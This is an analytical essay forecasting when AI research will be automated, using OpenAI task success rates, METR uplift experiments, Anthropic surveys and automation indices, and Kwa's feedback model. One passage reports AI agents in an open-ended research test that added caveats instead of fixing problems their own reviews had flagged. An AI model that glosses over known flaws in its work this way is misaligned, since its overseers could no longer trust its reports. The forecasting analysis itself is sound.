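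Two success rates are enough to draw a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. For the shorter tasks, 23% is −1.21 logits and 46% is −0.16, a gain of 1.05 in seven months, or 0.15 a month. For the longer tasks, the logit rose from −1.90 to −0.62, or 0.18 a month. Extending both lines from the middle of October gives these dates:

| Task length | Logits a month | 50% success | 90% success | 99% success |
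|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 0.15 | November 2026 | February 2028 | June 2029 |
| 4–8 hours | 0.18 | January 2027 | January 2028 | March 2029 |

The slopes are 1.8 and 2.2 logits a year, at least twice the 0.9 implied by Kwa's central values. The June 2029 date is within a month of the date Kokotajlo's inputs gave for 99% automation of coding. This agreement means little because success on a three-hour task and the automated share of a job are different quantities.

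In the table, AI reaches 90% and 99% success on the longer tasks before it does so on the shorter ones, which is implausible. The two lines cross in December 2027, at 87% success, and from then on AI would succeed more often at six-hour tasks than at three-hour tasks. At least one of the slopes must be wrong, or the mix of tasks changed between March and October.

Two points can't show whether a logistic curve is the right one, because any curve with two adjustable numbers can be made to pass through both. For the two-to-four-hour tasks, if the success rate rises in a straight line, by 3.3 percentage points a month, it reaches 99% in February 2028. If the failure rate, which fell from 77% in March to 54% in October, instead falls by the same proportion every month, the success rate reaches 99% in May 2033. The logistic curve gives June 2029.

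Small errors in the success rates also change the forecast. If the true figures were 26% and 43%, each three points from the published ones, the logistic date would move to July 2030. If they were 20% and 49%, it would move to October 2028.

The change in the mix of tasks could be a larger problem. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. If those were the only two kinds of task, raising the share of monitoring from 10% to 40% would lift the average success rate from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. The published rise could also understate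 the improvement, because researchers who learn that an agent is good may start giving it harder problems.

The Russian technology site ixbt reports two more rates in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments used to train and test models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single curve fitted to the average hides these differences, and the average may rise smoothly while the rates for the kinds of work that hold up full automation barely change.

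### Why 99% success is not 99% automation

Even a perfect forecast of these success rates would not determine the automation fraction, because the rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If those tasks take up half of a researcher's hours, an agent that completes 46% of them does at most 23% of the work, and less after subtracting the time the researcher spends checking results and fixing failures.

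The Rundown AI notes that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report had needed human intervention, and that the charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI revised its method for the November report, so the criticism may not fully apply to the newer figures.

Research projects also last much longer than eight hours. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks of two to four hours each, all of which must succeed. An agent with a 46% success rate on each task would complete all ten without help about once in 2,400 attempts. With a 99% success rate, it would complete all ten in about nine of every ten attempts. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because in practice someone would notice the failures and try again, but AI would then not have automated the work of noticing failures.

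The person who divides a project into tasks has already done some of the hardest work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues tested that skill. They gave AI agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days, then asked the original papers' authors to review the resulting papers. The reviewers rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them based on poor or synthetic data. When the agents' own automated reviews raised problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. Two papers are a tiny sample, and reviewers who know that a paper came from an AI may prefer the approach they took themselves. But a success rate on delegated three-hour tasks would not reveal this kind of failure.

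### Do benchmark horizons overstate real research work?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the companies' data to attack forecasts based on time horizons. He calculates that AI reaches 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. A common rule of thumb infers a model's 80% horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, doubling the horizon for every five points. It gives horizons 33 times too long for OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times too long for Google's. Naam puts the overestimate in the original *AI 2027* scenario at more than a hundredfold.

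Much of a gap like this is expected, because a task's length depends on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues compared people fixing issues in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR's horizons mostly reflect skilled people who are new to the task. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers working on familiar code, the same AI will have a much shorter horizon by that measure. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's human sample was so small and unrepresentative that the horizons are almost uninformative. That seems too strong for the trend, since a mistake in the human times affects all models alike, but it's a fair criticism of the horizons' absolute lengths.

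The tasks differ too. Kwa and colleagues list ways theirs are easier than real work: a computer can score them, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. They rated the longer tasks on 16 such kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier ones.

A constant gap, however large, only delays the forecast dates. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is therefore more important. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend or *AI 2027* implies. If he is right, forecasters have the slope wrong as well as the starting point.

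OpenAI's two length bands allow a rough check. Treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, and applying METR's formula gives a horizon for each month at either success rate:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

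OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index rose at 16.4 points a year, according to ixbt, so by the rule of thumb, time horizons should have grown about 3.8-fold over the seven months. The 80% horizon grew far less than that, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon came much closer. On tasks of fixed length, the gains of 0.15 and 0.18 logits a month are close to the 0.11 to 0.17 implied by METR's trend.

So whether real work falls further behind the benchmark depends on the success rate one picks. This is because OpenAI's curve of success against task length became flatter, with β falling from 1.0 to 0.66. Agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which is also why the two lines in the earlier extrapolation cross. If the flattening is real, agents are getting better at ambitious tasks while still failing unpredictably at simple ones. But it may come from researchers delegating different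 tasks in October than in March, in which case neither doubling time is reliable. The 80% figures are less reliable than the others because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour, although Naam's more detailed analysis gives the same 16 minutes.

Which of the two horizons matters depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. When a researcher can see at a glance whether the agent has succeeded, a 50% success rate on a two-hour task saves a lot of time. When checking takes almost as long as doing the work, even an 80% success rate may not make the agent worth using, and Naam's slower trend is the relevant one. Reaching 99% automation requires AI to do both the work that is quick to check and the work that is slow to check.

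The *AI 2027* forecasters can answer part of Naam's case. He acknowledges that they expected a gap between benchmark times and real ones, and Lifland's 10-year requirement explicitly allowed for it. Moving from a one-month requirement to 125 years adds ten and a half doublings, twice as many as Naam's factor of 33 represents. But such an allowance works only if the gap stays roughly constant. Kwa and colleagues found that between 2023 and 2025 models improved at similar rates on their messier and cleaner tasks. This is evidence against a widening gap, though a computer could score even the messiest of those tasks.

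The November study by Kinniment and colleagues partly addressed that limit by including tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results support Naam's view that the horizon leaves out an important part of research. To measure how quickly AI is improving at that part, researchers would need to repeat the same tests on later models.

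## Setting the parameters from uplift and automation data

A forecaster can avoid the gap between test tasks and real jobs by measuring directly how much AI helps with real work. Researchers have timed people working with and without AI, asked them how much more they get done with it, and measured how much of a company's work AI now does. A recent figure sets the forecast's starting level, and two figures from different dates give the slope.

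Estimates from 2026 of how much AI speeds up technical staff range from 1.04x to 12x, and the slopes differ by a factor of eight.

### Timing developers with and without AI

In a randomised experiment, chance decides which tasks a person does with AI, so the comparison doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks in advance, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each, and the developers recorded how long they took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, an error of about 40 percentage points.

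Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task times by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first study, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Dividing the time without AI by the time with AI gives uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x, but both intervals include no effect.

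METR thinks these figures are too low because of who took part and what they worked on. More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more of the keenest AI users. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so their recorded times are hard to interpret.

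METR estimates an overall speed-up of 6%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, finds speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, with an average of about 20% when values are deliberately chosen to favour high speed-ups. This helps show how far selection could have distorted METR's result, but no reanalysis can include data from people who never signed up.

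Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound for his own estimate of 2x. The three-parameter uplift model is very sensitive to small differences near 1x because it counts doublings of (uplift − 1). With his five-month doubling time and 20x threshold, an uplift of 2x in August 2026 gives an Automated Coder in May 2028, while 1.2x gives May 2029 and 1.04x gives April 2030. The difference between 1.04x and 1.2x is too small for an experiment of this size to detect reliably, but it moves the date by nearly a year. An uplift of exactly 1x, which is also consistent with the data, would never grow in this model.

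### Asking people what AI is worth to them

Surveys are cheaper, and they can reach people who would refuse to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more worthwhile work people produce with it). The median answer for speed was 3x, while three differently worded questions about value had medians between 1.4x and 2x. METR had expected the value figures to be lower, because people use AI for quick jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with.

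One of the value questions asked how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, which is close to serial uplift. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, a team would need as a replacement, which is parallel uplift. METR expected larger answers to the question about copies but didn't clearly find them. Respondents may not distinguish the two in practice, which would make it hard to convert their answers to an automation fraction, because the fraction depends heavily on the kind of uplift.

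Respondents also estimated their uplift a year earlier and a year ahead. The medians were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. AI's contribution (uplift − 1) thus rose from 0.3 to 1 in the first year, doubling every 7 months. Respondents expected it to rise from 1 to 1.5 in the second year, doubling every 20 months. Uplift would reach 20x in August 2028 if the remembered trend continued, or in June 2033 at the expected rate.

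Neither rate deserves much weight. The first relies on people's memory of a quantity they estimate badly even in the present. The second may only show that people forecast next year's gain by repeating roughly what they think they gained last year, which would make their forecasts linear even if the actual growth were exponential.

The size of the reported gains is also doubtful. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know how wrong developers' estimates were in 2025, reported lower gains than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

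### Anthropic's staff, and a doubling time of two months

Forecasts of AI research automation depend most on what happens inside AI companies, where the main evidence is Anthropic's polls of its own staff. In a survey about Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released in September 2025, the median reported uplift was 1.25x. Anthropic chose the respondents from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool. In March 2026 it polled 130 people across its research teams about a newer model, Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent reported producing about 4x as much as without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower.

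The AI Futures Project puts the two models seven months apart. Over that time, (uplift − 1) rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings, which gives a doubling time of about two months.

The group regards a doubling time of two months as too short, because Mythos Preview was better than Anthropic's long-term trend would have predicted. The group used the trend line from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate when a model as good as Mythos Preview would have appeared if progress had stayed on trend. Using that date instead of the real one gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Working backwards, 3.6 doublings at that rate take a little over a year, so the on-trend date must be around October 2026, half a year after the model's release.

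Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time again, to five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both sensed that uplift was growing more slowly. Each step matters to the forecast:

| Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Basis | From 2x in August 2026 to 20x |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | surveys, actual dates | April 2027 |
| 3.5 months | surveys, Mythos Preview moved onto the trend | November 2027 |
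| 5 months | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |

The correction to 3.5 months makes sense if Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, but it removes a real speedup if Anthropic has moved onto a faster trend. METR later estimated that the company's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, which suggests a faster trend. At that pace, progress that used to take 3.5 months takes 1.8 months, close to the figure before the correction.

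Exaggeration by staff is harder to correct for. The AI Futures Project argues that it doesn't affect the doubling time unless it has grown over the period, which is right if people overstate AI's contribution by the same proportion each time, but they may not. If the heavy users of September 2025 overestimated their speedup by as much as METR's developers had, subtracting 40 percentage points from 1.25x would give 0.85x, a slowdown, and the doubling time couldn't be calculated.

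The 4x estimate is just as shaky. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, guessed that AI with Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's technical staff by about 1.55x, and its research engineers by 1.75x. Replacing 4x with 1.75x, while keeping the corrected dates, lengthens the doubling time to about eight months. Kokotajlo's five months falls between the two estimates, which seems a fair compromise given how little anyone knows. Greenblatt also wrote that if he came to believe the true serial uplift was 4x, his median for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to 1.3. Most of that shift would come from learning that AI was already further along, and little from expecting faster progress.

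More recent polls give higher figures. In the autumn, Anthropic staff reported 12x for the best internal model, which according to The Indian Express was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Going from 4x in March to 12x in about October implies a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the corrected figure. But 12x is less than one doubling below Kokotajlo's 20x threshold, and would put the Automated Coder in early 2027 even with his slower doubling time. METR collected these answers through informal Slack polls and interviews, and only from people using the strongest model. The similar doubling times are mildly reassuring about the growth rate, but they don't make the 12x figure itself credible.

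The full AI Futures Model uses the same two inputs differently. Its coding module has three free parameters. Present-day uplift fixes one. Another describes how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty. The third is the capability level at which AI can do every coding task, and the forecaster chooses it so that uplift in the model grows at the rate observed today. Lifland and colleagues can then read off the Automated Coder's date without choosing a threshold such as 20x.

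### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

People are less likely to misremember output than productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as they had before AI agents. The company gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat until 2025, so the difference matters little unless the baseline includes that year. Kwa asked in July 2026 what an eightfold rise implies for research as a whole.

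He used a production function, a formula from economics that relates the inputs of some work to its output. The simplest, called Cobb-Douglas, is

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

where Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else that researchers produce, and β is the share of their time that went on coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half and assumes that AI gives no help with the rest. If C grows eightfold and N stays the same, Y grows by 8^0.5, or 2.83. The serial uplift for researchers is therefore about 2.8x. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, it would be 3.2x.

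Cobb-Douglas builds in an assumption about how well code can stand in for other work. Code and thinking might be like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other. Or they might be close substitutes, if a researcher can run a hundred quick experiments instead of reasoning carefully about which one to run. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 for shoes, 1 for Cobb-Douglas, and higher for closer substitutes. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a more general function that allows any σ:

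U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Here U is the researcher's uplift, g is how much more code a person produces per hour of coding, and M is the rise in total code, which is 8. The two equations assume that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. For each σ, Kwa found the g that gives M = 8 and then calculated U:

| σ | Code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
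|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it, so only a very large speed-up per hour could have produced eight times the code. That speed-up frees most of their day for other work. When code is a good substitute, they code nearly all day, and a modest speed-up per hour is enough to produce the same increase. Kwa thinks the top row is implausible, since Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding. At σ = 0, code output could never have more than doubled.

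This stability is partly luck, because Kwa shows that the effect of σ nearly vanishes when M is close to e², about 7.4, and 8 is close to that. If code output reaches 16 times the baseline, the same equations will give 3.2x to 4.9x for σ between 0.5 and 2. So the method will get less precise as AI writes more code.

The result also depends heavily on β, which Kwa sets at one half despite acknowledging substantial uncertainty. If coding had taken up 30% of researchers' time before AI, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would be 1.9x, and at 70% it would be 4.3x. That range is much wider than anything in the table. Anthropic could narrow it by publishing how its researchers spent their time before 2025.

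Kwa takes the objections to the eightfold figure itself more seriously, and notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusions. Anthropic, too, says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI may write longer code for the same job. In METR's early experiment, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per finished task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83, a rough central value, reduces it to 4.4-fold. Kwa then allows for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and estimates an uplift between 1.84x and 2.08x.

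He replies that verbosity can't explain most of the rise. Code per person was already 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it. It then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times the baseline in the next two quarters. He doubts that newer models are much wordier than the ones they replaced.

Much of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa infers a minimum value for it from how people choose to spend their time. If someone spends an hour with AI on a job that would have taken 25 hours by hand, they presumably think the result is worth at least an hour of ordinary work. Each of the 25 hours of hand coding replaced is then worth at least a twenty-fifth of an ordinary hour. This reasoning holds only if people spend their time sensibly, and Kwa concedes that coding with AI may just be more fun than the alternatives.

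Each objection alone leaves the uplift near 2x, but together they lower it further. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it is worthless, the eightfold rise becomes 2.7-fold and the Cobb-Douglas uplift becomes 1.6x, which is about Greenblatt's estimate. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x therefore looks somewhat high, though the code figures are hard to reconcile with the 1.04x from METR's experiment.

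The 2.5x estimate from the code data also suggests that the curve in Kwa's own timelines model starts too low. If 2.5x is serial uplift, the rule that serial uplift is the square root of parallel uplift gives an automation fraction of 84%, while his central values give about 45% for the same quarter. Starting the curve at 84% and keeping its slope of 0.9 logits a year would bring 99% automation forward from September 2031 to August 2029. If 2.5x is closer to parallel uplift, the fraction is 60% and the date is early 2031.

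The three quarterly figures also give a growth rate. With Cobb-Douglas and β at one half, they imply uplifts of 1.6x, 2.4x and 2.8x. Over the six months, (uplift − 1) doubled every 3.6 months on average, again close to the corrected survey figure. But about two thirds of the growth came in the quarter when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. In the following quarter, the doubling time was eight months.

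### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes figures that resemble the automation fraction. One is the share of merged code that Claude wrote, which rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. If we take the first figure as 3%, a logistic curve through the two points reaches 99% in March 2027. That date applies only to writing code, which is one part of an engineer's job. People still decide what the code should do and review it.

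In September 2026 the company introduced a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records to see how its research gets done. It rated the work on an Epoch AI scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

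Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that by August more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5.

A logistic curve through these readings is a straight line in logits. It rises from −4.60 (a 1% share) to −1.05 (26%) in six months, or 0.59 logits a month. At that rate, it takes another nine and a half months to rise the 5.64 logits to 99%, which gives a date of early June 2027. Because the February share was below 1%, the true slope through the two points is steeper and the date earlier. If the share was 0.5%, the line would reach 99% in April 2027.

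This slope is far steeper than the others. For comparison, the uplift figures below are converted to automation fractions with uplift = 1/(1−f):

| Source of the slope | Logits a year | Time from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's central values | 0.9 | 5.1 years |
| METR's usage survey, March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.2 | 3.8 years |
| Kokotajlo's doubling time | 1.7 | 2.8 years |
| Anthropic's staff surveys, corrected | 2.4 | 1.9 years |
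| Claude's share of merged code | 3.9 | 1.2 years |
| Anthropic's index | at least 7.1 | under 8 months |

OpenAI's task success rates gave about 2 logits a year, near the middle of the table.

The index probably rises so fast because it counts tasks that cross a threshold. If Claude was already doing most of a task in February but needed slightly too much direction to count as leading, a modest improvement would move the whole task into the higher category. When many tasks are just below the threshold, the share above it can jump while the amount of human work falls only a little.

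People also still spend time on the tasks that Claude leads. Suppose supervising such a task takes 10% of the time a person would need to do it alone, and collaborating with Claude on a task takes 50%. With 26% of the work led by Claude, another 64% collaborative and the rest untouched by AI, the automation fraction in August would be about 55%, close to what Kwa and Kokotajlo assume. If Claude led 99% of the work, the fraction would be only about 90%, and parallel uplift would be about 10x, compared with 100x if 99% of the work were fully automated. The percentages for human time are invented, but any realistic allowance for supervision has a similar effect.

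An internal Anthropic study suggests that supervising AI takes a lot of time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents in the study spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model might credit Claude with leading work that a researcher would say she had directed. Such errors would not move the fitted date much. If the true August share was 15%, the logistic curve would still reach 99% by late September 2027. The choice of curve matters far more, and as with OpenAI's success rates, two readings fix the logistic curve's two parameters exactly and leave no data to test its shape. A straight line through the same readings reaches 99% in early 2028. If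 the share that Claude doesn't lead keeps shrinking by a quarter every six months, as it did between February and August, Claude's share reaches 99% around the start of 2034.

More readings would help. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, describes an Anthropic chart that goes back to August 2025, so it has more than two readings. The early ones would add little unless Anthropic published exact values, because 0.1% and 0.9% look the same on a chart but are 2.2 logits apart. Later readings would be much more informative, because the logistic curve puts the share at 50% in early October 2026 and 67% by mid-November, whereas the straight line gives 33% and 39%.

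Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, but in mid-October EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) was still citing the September report. On 5 November Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of its speed of progress within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders may not be able to check the details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. A new index reading made the same way as the August one would still be enough to tell the logistic curve from the straight line.

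## Adding feedback from automation to research progress

The lines fitted so far have a constant slope, but automation could change it. If AI takes over more of the research, a company finds better algorithms sooner, and those algorithms let AI take over still more. Nobody can yet measure how strong this loop is, because AI did too little of the research before 2025 for the loop to matter. Forecasters therefore model it using assumptions about how labour and chips turn into progress. Kwa did this with two equations in about 15 hours, using parts that earlier forecasters had developed.

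At the middle of his ranges the loop is surprisingly weak. It brings 99% automation forward by about nine months.

### Kwa's two equations

S' = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v(ln(CS) − ln E50))

Several letters have new meanings here:

- S is software efficiency, and S' is how fast it is rising.
- L is the amount of human research labour and C is computing power. Kwa sets the future path of both in advance.
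- f is the automation fraction, and σ is the logistic function.
- α measures how much research gains from extra labour, and ζ how much it gains from extra computing power.
- β measures how much harder software is to improve as it gets better.
- v is the automation velocity, and E50 is the halfway level of effective compute, written E½ earlier and E_hac by Kwa.

The equation for f is the earlier S-curve against effective compute, with E written as CS. In the equation for S', which describes research, human labour enters as L/(1−f), the workforce multiplied by its parallel uplift. AI supplies CS/f of labour to each automated task, but Kwa drops this term because only the human share takes time in his model.

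Labour and computing power then combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, the form Kwa also used to interpret Anthropic's code output. At the middle of his ranges, the exponent on labour (α) is about 0.21 and the exponent on computing power (ζ) is about 0.69. Ten times as many workers would therefore produce 1.6 times as much research, while ten times as much computing power would produce nearly 5 times as much.

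The last factor, S^(1−β), comes from a growth model named after the economist Charles Jones, in which ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by S makes its effect clearer:

g_S = S'/S = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

Here g_S is the proportional growth rate of software efficiency. With β at 0.65, researchers need 1.57 times as much labour and computing power, suitably combined, each time S doubles to keep software growing at the same rate. If β were 0, a steady research effort would produce steady exponential growth.

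METR lists eight assumptions behind the forecast, which Kwa calls educated guesses based on other models and on asking around:

| Quantity | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency, January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Automation fraction, January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share, α/(α+ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns to labour and computing power, α+ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
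| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour, L | doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power, C | grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then 2x a year in 2030, slowing to 1.25x by 2058 |

Kwa adds that David Rein would narrow the range for 1/v to 2.1–4.2, which would make automation slower on average. The starting fraction determines E50, so E50 doesn't need its own range.

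With these assumptions, Kwa's median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in his summary and mid-2032 in his later observations. He doesn't explain the discrepancy, but it hardly matters, since he says he hasn't thought much about the exact parameter values and so puts little weight on the exact date.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose the automation fraction rises from 37.5% to 50%. People used to do 62.5% of the work and now do 50%, so each task left to them gets 1.25 times as much labour. Raising 1.25 to the power 0.21 gives 1.05, so research speeds up by 5%. Software efficiency, which was growing fivefold a year, now grows 5.4-fold. This makes effective compute grow faster, which raises the slope of the automation line from 0.90 to 0.93 logits a year.

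Once machines do an eighth of AI research, the next step in automation arrives only 3% sooner. The effect shrinks at each stage because labour is the less important input to research, and because software is only one of two sources of growth in effective compute. Improving software also makes further improvements harder.

A forecaster can easily count the effect of automation twice. The fivefold growth observed in January 2026 already includes any help from AI, so a model that multiplies this growth by AI's total uplift will overestimate the speed of progress. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project found a related error in its own model. The code had treated the current rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI. The group now considers this assumption increasingly false, and it would have made the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder too early. Kwa's equation avoids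 double counting by matching fivefold growth to the January automation fraction, so only automation beyond that level speeds up research.

### What changes the growth rate

To see whether software progress will speed up or slow down, take the logarithm of the growth rate:

ln g_S = α ln L − α ln(1−f) + ζ ln C − β ln S

Then differentiate with respect to time. The derivative of ln L is the growth rate of labour, g_L, and likewise for C and S. The derivative of −ln(1−f) is f'/(1−f), where f' is the rate at which f is rising. On a logistic curve f' is r × f × (1−f), so this term is just r × f. The result is

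d(ln g_S)/dt = α(g_L + rf) + ζg_C − βg_S

If the right-hand side is zero, software efficiency keeps growing at its present rate. A value of 0.1 means the growth rate itself is rising by about 10% a year. Hiring, automation and new chips raise this value, and the growing difficulty of finding improvements lowers it.

In January 2026, g_L is ln 2 (0.69), g_C is ln 2.6 (0.96), g_S is ln 5 (1.61) and r is 0.90. With the middle value of every range, and reading "until 2029" as the start of that year, the four terms are:

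| Term | January 2026 | End of 2028 | Start of 2029, after inputs slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, αg_L | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Automation, αrf | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Computing power, ζg_C | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Rising difficulty, −βg_S | −1.05 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| Total | −0.17 | 0.01 | −0.31 |

(The middle column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.)

In January 2026 the positive terms offset more than four fifths of the rising difficulty, so software growth slows only from 5x a year to about 4.3x before steadying. It steadies partly because difficulty rises more slowly when software improves more slowly, and partly because automation contributes more than twice as much at the end of 2028 as it did three years earlier. Computing power remains the largest positive term throughout.

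Following the equations forward from January 2026 gives this path:

| Start of year | Automation fraction | Slope, logits a year | Growth in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 37.5% | 0.90 | 5.0x a year |
| 2027 | 59% | 0.85 | 4.4x |
| 2028 | 77% | 0.84 | 4.3x |
| 2029 | 89% | 0.76 | 4.3x |
| 2030 | 94% | 0.66 | 3.3x |
| 2031 | 97% | 0.61 | 2.9x |
| 2032 | 98% | 0.59 | 2.7x |

The automation fraction reaches 99% in early 2033, a few months after Kwa's median. On the same path, research output at the start of 2035 is about 600 times its January 2026 level, and software is about 40,000 times as efficient. As a check on the arithmetic, these figures can be compared with Kwa's, and both fall within his reported ranges of 300x to 3,000x for research output and, in most simulations, 1,000x to 10,000,000x for software efficiency.

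The straight line with a constant slope of 0.9 reached 99% in September 2031. So adding the feedback loop makes the date more than a year later, which is the opposite of what one might expect. This happens because the equation that lets automation speed up research also makes research harder over time and depends on inputs that slow down. Changing one assumption at a time separates these effects:

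| Version of the forecast | 99% automation |
|---|---|
| Straight line, software always growing 5x a year | September 2031 |
| Full equations, labour and computing power growing as in 2026 | end of 2031 |
| Full equations, Kwa's slowdown after 2029 | early 2033 |
| As above, but AI's help with research stays at its January 2026 level | late 2033 |

The slowdown in the growth of labour and computing power delays automation by about 13 months, which more than offsets the nine months gained from the feedback loop. Slower growth in computing power reduces both the amount of research and, directly, the effective compute of the best AI, while slower hiring reduces only the amount of research.

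### Will companies really slow down in 2029?

Kwa's slowdown in the growth of computing power is an input to the model, so automation can't change it. This assumption is awkward because, on the central path, AI can do almost 90% of AI research when the slowdown starts, and investors would then have more reason than ever to pay for chips.

In GATE, a model from Epoch AI that includes this reaction, investors anticipate the returns from automating most work and start spending before AI has produced much value. Investment in computing power in the model may exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level when Epoch AI released GATE. If anything like this happened, Kwa's forecast date would be too late.

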